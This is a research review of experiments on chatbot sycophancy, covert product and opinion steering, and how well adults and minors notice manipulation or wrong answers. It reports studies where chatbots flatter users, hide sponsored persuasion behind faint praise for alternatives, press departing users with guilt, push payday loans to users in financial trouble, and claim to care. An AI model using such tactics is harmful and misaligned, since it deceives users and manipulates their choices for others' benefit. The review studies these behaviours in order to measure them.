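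The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, narrowing the gap between them by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. If they had taken its arguments at face value, they should have moved further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

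Still, nearly all of this benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, where 77% of the arguments were supporting ones, although its users ended up no further apart than people who decided alone. The useful information and the slant seem to have had opposite effects, and the information had the stronger effect in the ordinary chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and take this into account. In an invented example, a chatbot approves of 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, and a user thinks their plan has an even chance of being good. If the user knows these rates, approval should raise their estimate only to 54%, while disapproval should cut it to 20%. A user who expects flattery can therefore discount the praise and still learn a lot from the rare criticism.

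People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less, as we would expect if experience teaches users to discount agreement. But the researchers inferred this discounting from people's choices, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. They may have sensed a problem, but the difference is too small for many of them to have found the chatbot objectionable.

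A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so two people whose answers to that question move closer together haven't necessarily become wiser. The chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well on questions of this kind, but either useful advice or the false certainty that Batista and Griffiths describe would explain that. Researchers can tell the two apart only on questions with correct answers, and there the advice did help.

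The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, so the slant in the experiment's ordinary chatbot was fairly typical. This slant has shown no clear trend since 2024.

### Similar opinions, different ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that the degree of sycophancy made little visible difference to people's opinions. They built four versions of a chatbot on GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, an ordinary one, a mildly sycophantic one and an extremely sycophantic one. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions,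 depending on the version, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also had no group that thought about the questions without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version changed people's views. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests, so the more sycophantic versions may have had limited room to add to that.

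People became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. This is consistent with the idea that agreement gives people less reason to reconsider, but the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. The extremely sycophantic version also doesn't fit the pattern, since people lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions with it.

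The ratings are better evidence of whether participants noticed the sycophancy. Participants rated the extremely sycophantic chatbot about as respectful, satisfying and trustworthy as the ordinary one. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the extreme version ended up with the right answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 81.9% for the accurate one. Participants had no reason to suspect this, because they were discussing opinions and never saw the chatbot abandon a correct answer. A person who finds a chatbot trustworthy when discussing workweeks can then trust it just as much when asking about a medicine.

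The accurate version got the lowest ratings. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the extremely flattering version, and people trusted it less than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked its tone more than its honesty. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good with all four versions.

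### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments compared sycophancy with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism, Batista and Griffiths with random evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann with no advice at all. Flattery could easily leave people worse off than criticism would but better off than no advice. A chatbot that challenges people may also have effects of its own, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of agreement by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

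The chatbot's knowledge also matters. It can explain tax brackets to someone leaning towards the wrong choice, but it knows about a quarrel only what one of the parties has told it. Its advice is not necessarily worse on moral questions, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions. Whether people have something to defend may matter more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were deciding what to do with a few dollars, while Cheng and colleagues' were judging something they had already done, or imagined having done. Conlon and Schwardmann name politics and personal conflict as areas where sycophancy might do more harm.

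The evidence is less clear on how much noticing flattery protects users. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that experience leads users to discount agreement. If so, general awareness could protect people who never spot a flattering reply. Bo and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, since the agreeable chatbot harmed frequent chatbot users less, although they noticed its agreeableness no more often than others did. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a survey of students, points the other way. Students who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic reported less control over their own learning and more dependence on AI. This doesn't support the idea that noticing flattery keeps people independent, but the survey can't show cause and effect, and dependent students may see more flattery because they use the tutor more.

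Knowing that chatbots flatter people also doesn't supply the criticism that a chatbot left out. In the invented example, approval should raise a well-informed user's confidence that the plan is good from 50% to only 54%. Discounting the approval this way avoids false certainty, but the user still has almost no idea whether the plan is good. If the plan is bad, there was a four in five chance that the chatbot would approve it.

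## Whether users notice that they are being steered

Users can sometimes recognize flattery by its gushing praise, but steering toward a product or an opinion may have no such clue. A chatbot's recommendation of a thriller can look the same whether the book suits the user or its publisher paid for the mention. To notice the steering, a user has to see that the chatbot presents some options more favorably than others, and then suspect a reason other than the quality of those options.

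### Five ways to sell a book

The book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether people notice that they are being steered. American e-book readers chose from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles, unaware that a fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so they had only the on-screen descriptions to judge them by.

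Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search page:** sponsored books came first on each page of results.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a sponsored book came first in each set of five, but every book kept its original catalog description.
- **Persuading chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored books.
- **Labeled persuading chatbot:** the instructions to persuade were the same, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
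- **Subtle persuading chatbot:** the chatbot had further instructions to hide its persuasion so that people wouldn't notice any bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
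| Persuading, labeled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them made them choose sponsored books more often, and the effect was about the same for all five models.

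Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading chatbot raised the share of users choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points, and the subtle one raised it by 14. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to hide the persuasion, because even with the persuading chatbot, more than three-quarters of users reported no bias.

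### What the detection score measures

The detection score combines people's survey answers about whether they noticed any bias and which books the system had favored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. The table gives the average over the whole group, which is roughly the product of the two preceding columns. For the persuading chatbot, 22.3% times 80.1% is 17.9%.

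A low score could therefore mean that many people sensed a bias but blamed the wrong books, or that few people sensed one at all. With the persuading chatbots, it was mostly that few people sensed a bias. Those who did usually knew which books the chatbot favored. Failing to name a sponsored book also doesn't lower the score, so someone who saw four and correctly named only one scores 100%.

Some people report bias whatever they have seen, so the search page's 11.7% can serve as a false alarm rate. This gives a d′ of about 0.4 for the persuading chatbot, 0.1 for the subtle one and 0.9 for the labeled one. The search page did put sponsored books first, so a few of its reports may have been justified, in which case the true values would be slightly higher. Reports of bias were not significantly more common with the subtle chatbot than with the search page or the neutral chatbot. But the 59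 people in the subtle group who did report bias mostly named the right books, so some of them had noticed actual bias.

Everyone in the labeled group was shown a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, yet six in ten said afterward that they had noticed no bias. Some may have skipped the warning or, as the researchers suspect, may not have considered labeled sponsorship a bias. Most people in the group still chose a sponsored book, so whatever they knew about the promotion gave them little protection.

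### Faint praise for the alternatives

To see how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three AI models label the techniques in each book description, and checked a sample of the labels against human judgments. The persuading chatbot used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for the others, by 96 percentage points. Compared with sponsored books, the others more often received caveats or warnings (by 55 points) and flat, perfunctory descriptions (by 42 points).

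People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Linking the sponsored book to the person's tastes had the third-strongest association with choosing it. These associations don't show that the techniques caused the choices, because the chatbot chose its techniques to fit each conversation. Nearly every conversation contained superlatives, so the data can't show whether they worked.

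If describing the alternatives unfavorably does matter most, that would help explain why so few people noticed. Readers know superlatives from advertising, but a warning that a novel starts slowly looks like candid advice, and a dull description makes the book seem dull. To see the slant, a reader would have to compare the five descriptions and wonder why only one was enthusiastic. The subtle chatbot gave readers even fewer clues. Its descriptions of sponsored books were only 29 words longer than the others, compared with 67 for the ordinary persuading chatbot, and the difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8.

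### Keeping the book after learning the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each of the five groups kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterward |
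|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading, labeled | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading subtly | 38.2% | 33.0% |

In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, about 16% of those who had kept their book gave it up after the explanation, compared with about 8% in the search group. People in the labeled group gave up their book as often as those in the other two chatbot groups, although they should already have known what the explanation told them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the sponsored products without making people see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The explanation also described the study as one of AI manipulation, which may have led people to give up their book regardless of what they already knew.

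The researchers conclude that the chatbots created "genuine conviction", because most people stood by their choice even after learning about the steering. That conclusion may be too strong, because participants could swap the book only for a dollar, not for a different book. Someone who would have preferred another book without the chatbot's influence could still sensibly keep this one. The sponsored books were also a random selection from those that matched the person's request, so they were probably about as good as the rest.

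Many participants also cared little about the books. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, and almost everyone took the money when a pilot version offered two dollars. People with weak preferences are presumably easier to steer and have less reason to ask why a book was recommended.

### Tactics that people recognize side by side

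People are much better at noticing that they are being steered when they can also see an honest answer. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people two replies to each of 11 requests. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic based on a real incident, and the other did not. Participants didn't know this. For each pair, the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

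| What the chatbot did | Participants who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Became sexual while role-playing with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Recommended particular night lights, with prices, to someone who had asked which color of light helps with sleep | 31 of 34 |
| Posed as a licensed mental health counselor | 29 of 34 |
| Gave a very long explanation of a simple coding error | 19 of 34 |
| Praised the user's character without giving reasons | 17 of 34 |
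| Gave no indication of where its material came from | 15 of 34 |

Participants were quickest to object when the chatbot broke a clear social rule, for example by claiming credentials it couldn't have. They also reacted to unprompted personal questions and to a one-sided answer about an election. Some recognized the long coding explanation because it annoyed them, and one called it "pointless".

Participants tended to miss tactics that resembled ordinary helpfulness. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and felt they were on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulated them on their courage. One participant found this "heart-warming" and took it for real kindness. People expect a chatbot to be polite and encouraging, so excessive warmth doesn't stand out as a tactic. Some participants recognized a tactic but liked it anyway because they found it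 comforting, convenient or entertaining.

Having seen a specific trick before helped people notice it. One participant was suspicious of the night lights because a chatbot had once answered a request for product advice with random Amazon links. But people who rated their own understanding of AI highly did not consistently notice more steering.

Differences between the studies may explain why 91% of these participants recognized commercial steering, while only 22% of the people using the persuading chatbot in the book experiment reported any bias. Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and the interviewer asked about manipulation while they were looking at both. The products were also out of place, since the user had asked about the color of light, not what to buy. In the book experiment, people had asked for recommendations, so a recommendation did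 not seem suspicious. Shi and colleagues' participants were also an unusual group, as they were all between 18 and 29 and used chatbots regularly, and many studied computing.

The 91% figure is therefore better evidence of what people consider manipulative than of what they notice while using a chatbot. The travel-planning experiment with the cartoon watchdog was closer to ordinary use, and its participants flagged only about a tenth of the manipulative messages, even after a briefing on the tactics.

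### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The largest research program on AI manipulation doesn't measure recognition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, the model had no instruction to manipulate and was not supposed to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that leaned toward one option.

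The chatbot affected investment choices most. Among people who had first preferred the other fund, 65% switched to the one the manipulative chatbot favored, compared with 62% when the chatbot had only the goal and 35% with the cards. The effects were smaller for public policy, and for supplements the chatbot with only a goal did no better than the cards. Because the cards were slanted too, comparing them with the chatbot shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument.

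Akbulut and colleagues also had another AI model look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's messages when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions changed people's minds on policy about equally often, so more manipulation did not reliably bring more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt went with smaller changes in belief. Participants may have recognized and resisted these appeals, or the chatbot may have resorted to them with people who were already unconvinced.

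None of the survey questions asked whether participants had noticed the steering. The closest asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot gave "a balanced and objective perspective" and whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves.

| Topic | Balanced and objective (goal only / told to manipulate) | Main priority was helping me (goal only / told to manipulate) |
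|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.56 / 3.47 | 3.80 / 3.82 |
| Public policy | 3.70 / 3.50 | 3.64 / 3.50 |
| Supplements | 2.48 / 2.64 | 2.73 / 2.99 |

The chatbot was most influential on investments, where it argued for one fund, yet the average participant leaned toward calling it balanced. In the policy conversations, manipulative messages were more than three times as common in one version as in the other, but participants rated that version only 0.2 points lower for balance. People rated the supplement chatbot least balanced, and it also had the least influence. Noticing the slant may have protected them, but they also found this chatbot repetitive and poorly informed, which could explain both the low rating and the weak influence.

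These ratings are a weak substitute for asking people directly whether they noticed the steering. Someone can see that an adviser is arguing for one side and still think the advice is fair, and an average of 3.5 could combine people who saw the slant clearly with people who missed it. In an evaluation this large, adding one question about whether the chatbot seemed to favor a particular outcome would have provided far more evidence on recognition than any other study has.

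### Staying after saying goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and their makers benefit when people keep chatting. In a 2025 working paper, De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly four in ten received emotionally manipulative replies. These included appeals to guilt about leaving and hints that the user was about to miss something.

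The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The manipulative farewells increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people who get an ordinary goodbye have little reason to write more. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

Unlike the book buyers, many people seem to have felt this kind of pressure. The tactics led participants to rate the app as more manipulative and made them more inclined to stop using it. Clingy or coercive messages provoked the strongest objections. A person who replies angrily to a chatbot that pressures them to stay has probably recognized the manipulation, but has also stayed in the conversation. Appeals to curiosity may be harder to recognize because the user feels interested rather than pressured.

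These results come from adults in short experimental chats. Someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year may take a guilt-inducing goodbye as affection, much as a participant in Shi and colleagues' study took praise for stopping medication as kindness.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A writing assistant can influence people without giving them any advice. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favor one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and they also moved toward it in a survey afterward.

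Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in two experiments with about 2,600 people, on issues such as the death penalty. Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The assistant also changed attitudes more than similar suggestions that people read as a list. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

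Writers can easily miss this steering because an autocomplete suggestion doesn't look like an argument, so they have no cause to ask who is making it. Once they accept a suggestion, it becomes part of their own text. Each suggestion, such as a phrase saying that social media helps friends stay in touch, is also harmless on its own. The bias lies in what the assistant suggests and leaves out over the whole series. Writers can reject a phrase they disagree with, but that gives them only partial control over which considerations come to mind.

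### Experimenters' instructions and real products

Most of these results depend on secret instructions that researchers wrote. Ordinary chatbots may have no such instructions, so the experiments could exaggerate how much steering people encounter. They show what a company could do, but not whether companies are doing it.

Advertising in chatbots has already begun, however. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT ads were reportedly bringing in money at an annual rate of about $100 million. When OpenAI announced the test, it promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence the answers. If the company keeps to this, its ads are much more like the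 labeled results on a search page than like the persuading chatbot. Users could then recognize the ads by their labels, but would have to trust that the ads had not influenced the answers.

The boundary may be hard to maintain, because a model can favor a sponsor without being instructed to persuade. Maier and colleagues repeated and extended earlier tests in which a chatbot works as a travel assistant for a website and its instructions mention the site's sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The chatbot can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a flight on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 81%.

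In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. The ten models brought up the sponsored alternative 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship, so a traveler could not tell from the reply that the airline had paid. The most troubling result came from a test that did instruct the models to promote sponsors, which were payday lenders. The user described money troubles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials.

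Maier and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether people would have noticed the steering or taken the expensive flight. They also didn't test the leading models of late 2026. They did find a defense that doesn't depend on users noticing the steering. When the simulated user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1.0% of trials. A table shows the prices side by side, while a single recommendation leaves out that comparison. A table would help less with novels, where buyers have little to compare except the descriptions.

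A chatbot can also shift people's opinions without being told to argue for a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 616 British adults rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism has "not gone far enough" or "gone too far". Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
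|---|---|
| No position | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points toward "too far" |

Participants rated the three versions about equally persuasive, although one moved opinions more than twice as far as the others. How persuasive people find a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changed their minds. Frantzi and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had noticed a slant. They attribute the shift in the first group to a leaning that GPT-4o picked up in training, but the arguments on one side may also have been more familiar or more convincing. Without a hidden goal, this is influence rather than manipulation in the strict sense, but it would be just as hard for a user to detect, and there would be no sponsor to disclose.

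The companion apps are the best answer to the objection, since De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells in products people were already using. There is less evidence that commercial chatbots secretly push products as the book-selling chatbot did. That kind of steering leaves few traces in a conversation, so outsiders would struggle to tell how common it is without seeing a company's instructions to its model.

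The experiments could also understate some dangers. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, but they note that a real advertiser could promote each product to the people most likely to want it. Such a recommendation would be more persuasive and harder to recognize as steering, because it would often be good advice. On the other hand, people buying something expensive would probably compare prices and read reviews, and people who use the same shopping assistant for months might learn to distrust it. Covert influence also doesn't necessarily build up over time, since the chatbot that secretly argued against users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks barely changed those views.

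## What children and teenagers recognize

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested adults. Children and teenagers use many of the same chatbots, mostly for fun and homework but sometimes for advice about their bodies or feelings. Large surveys cover what they know and say about AI, but the experiments on how they use it are much smaller and mostly concern schoolwork.

### What minors know

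In March 2026, 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 answered a survey for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. Older children were more likely to have used a chatbot and much more likely to have asked AI about personal matters.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have asked AI about their health or body (AI users only) | 42% | 60% | 75% |
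| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users only) | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Have heard from school this year how to tell if AI information is accurate | 42% | 58% | 58% |

The survey also asked children whether AI systems "can tell the difference between things that are true and things that are false". 42% said yes, 35% correctly said no and 23% didn't know. Children who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works did hardly better, with 37% answering correctly. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% against 15%), but no more likely to answer correctly.

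Common Sense Media counts "no" as the right answer, which is debatable. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, so a child who answered "probably true" may only have meant that AI is usually right. The 42% therefore probably includes many children who know that chatbots make mistakes.

British children also seem fairly relaxed about chatbots' advice. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online safety group Internet Matters, describes a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who had used chatbots, 40% had no concerns about following their advice, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. Half of the vulnerable children, defined as those with special educational needs or a condition that requires professional help, had no concerns. Some of these children asked about what to wear, where being unconcerned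 is reasonable, but others asked about mental health or sex.

Many American teenagers expect AI to do worse than people at some tasks. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, found that 47% thought AI would do worse than people whose job is hiring, while 15% thought it would do better. Teenagers were also more likely to expect AI to do worse than doctors at diagnosis than to do better. Only 26% felt extremely or very confident about using chatbots. Among those who expected AI to be bad for society, about a third mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, and about a tenth mentioned misinformation or difficulty telling what is real.

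### Companions and discomfort

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which teenagers talk to as friends or characters. Nearly three in four had used a companion and half used one regularly, according to the announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

These figures depend on the survey's broad definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" to text or talk with, which included ChatGPT if a teenager used it that way. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots (Education Week, 2025). McClain and colleagues asked about particular uses and got much lower figures: 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

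Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 34% of users in the companion survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. This hints that teenagers can notice when something is wrong, but discomfort is a poor guide to whether they would notice flattery, which is usually pleasant.

Parents may not hear about a problem even when a child notices it. In the 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 reported that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

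### Younger children

Children begin to judge machines by their accuracy before they start school. In a 2013 study by Danovitch and Alzahabi, preschoolers who had seen one computer give correct answers and another give wrong ones preferred to learn from the accurate one. To tell which was accurate, they had to know the right answers already, as they would for the name of a familiar object. A child who asks a chatbot about dinosaurs usually can't check the answer this way because they don't already know it.

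Knowing the right answer doesn't always protect children either. In a 2018 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, adults and children made easy visual judgments after a group of small humanoid robots had all given the same wrong answer. The adults resisted the robots, but the children, aged seven to nine, often went along with them. Since the children could see the correct answer, they mainly failed to resist the robots, not to recognize the error. A group of robots in the room may exert more pressure than text on a screen.

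Many older children attribute feelings to machines. In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent time with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Most believed the robot was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children, but more than half still treated the robot as having a mind and a social life.

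Children may think differently about chatbots than about robots, which have bodies and faces. British children sometimes call chatbots "he" or "she", and 35% of those who used them told Internet Matters that it was like talking to a friend. This doesn't necessarily mean they think the chatbot has feelings. According to Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for children*, six in ten parents worried that their children believed chatbots were real people, but this figure doesn't measure what the children believed.

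### Whether teenagers notice poor answers

By about age ten, children can recognize an unsatisfying answer and ask for more information, according to research reviewed in *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own experiment suggests that much older students often don't do this with a chatbot.

In one study, 63 French students aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to investigate six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. Some suggestions were precise, while others left out context and tended to produce vague answers. Students judged each suggestion, decided whether to use it, and rated every reply for usefulness.

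Of the replies that experts considered poor, students rated 71.4% as clear and useful, and only 22% of students ever asked a follow-up question, according to a summary in AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*. Judging whether students could tell good replies from poor ones also requires the share of good replies they rated as useful. A share of 95% would show some ability to tell them apart, while 70% would show none.

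Students in the experiment also ignored problems they had noticed. They used suggested questions they had judged to be poor 75.9% of the time, not much less than the 84.9% for questions they considered good. This may have been a sensible shortcut, since trying a poor question takes only a few seconds and students could ask another afterwards, though most evidently didn't ask another.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a two-hour workshop would help. Students aged 13 to 15 at one French school learned how language models work and fail, and practiced judging and revising questions on unrelated topics. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 students who had not taken the workshop solved science problems much like those in the earlier experiment.

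| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was poor | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used the suggested question when it was good | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest change was that follow-up questions doubled. Students who had taken the workshop were also more accurate in judging the chatbot's replies. They were somewhat better at telling good suggested questions from poor ones (a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but that difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on problems they had noticed.

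Suspicion without skill could lower students' scores. Students who had not taken the workshop scored about four points lower when they replaced a good suggested question with their own than when they accepted one, a drop not seen among students who had taken it.

The researchers assigned students by class instead of individually, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 students who took the workshop but missed the test. The poor replies in both French experiments were mostly vague or incomplete, so the results are limited evidence of how well students catch a specific, confident falsehood.

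Teenagers' claims to be careful users are weak evidence that they are, because the two experiments had mixed results on whether students' self-descriptions predict their behavior. In the earlier one, students who reported more awareness and control of their own thinking were better at telling good questions from poor ones, while those with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse. In the larger workshop study, similar questionnaires had almost no correlation with students' scores and did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

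### Following wrong answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) used answers that were definitely wrong to test 36 Estonians in their last year of high school. All were 18 or 19, so they were legally adults but close in age to older minors.

Each student solved eight math puzzles from a competition for younger pupils. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and reasoning, and students chose whether to use the answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Students accepted the wrong answers 52.1% of the time and rejected the right ones 28.5% of the time. All but two students accepted at least one wrong answer.

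Before the puzzles, everyone read a short introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it well, with screenshots of hallucinations. The extra reading took about three and a half minutes.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Rejected a right answer | 19.1% | 36.8% |

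The lesson nearly doubled underreliance, a statistically significant increase, but the drop in overreliance was small enough to be chance. Students who had read about hallucinations rejected more answers but were no better at telling which ones were wrong. If rejections are treated as flags, d′ was about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it, though with so few students this difference could easily be chance too.

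Taking longer had a similar effect. Students who spent more time deciding accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

The French workshop may have worked better because it lasted two hours and gave students practice. The tasks also differed. Someone who suspects that a reply is too vague can ask a follow-up question, but checking a suspicious answer to a math puzzle requires solving the puzzle.

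### A chatbot that talks like a friend

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran the experiment closest to the concerns about AI companions, *I am here for you*. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot talks like a friend: "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it is supportive but says that AI has no feelings and speaks in general terms about what helps students.

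Excluding those who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure, 66.8% of the children preferred the friend-like one, 13.8% the plain one, and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the friend-like chatbot and 28.8% the plain one.

| Children's average rating, out of 5 | Friend-like | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
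| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's style affected trust and closeness but not helpfulness, because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant after adjustments. But the raw gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, so children may have thought the friend-like chatbot was better at its job. The plain chatbot was also rather stilted, with lines such as "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". A better-written chatbot that was still plainly artificial might have done better.

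Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Both gaps were more than half a standard deviation. The chatbot can't have caused these differences, since the children only read a short transcript.

The experiment doesn't show whether children believed the chatbot's claim to care about them. A child can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still prefer the kinder wording, as an adult might prefer a cheerful recorded voice on a phone line. Asking the children whether the chatbot really cared would have helped to show which of them believed it.

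### Why minors might be more vulnerable

Psychologists offer several developmental reasons to expect minors to do worse than adults. One is that source monitoring, the ability to remember where information came from, improves through childhood. A child could therefore be more likely than an adult to remember a chatbot's false claim as something they learned in class. But adults are already poor at remembering what came from AI, and the French and Estonian experiments tested students' judgments only during the task, so they can't show whether younger users forget the source more often.

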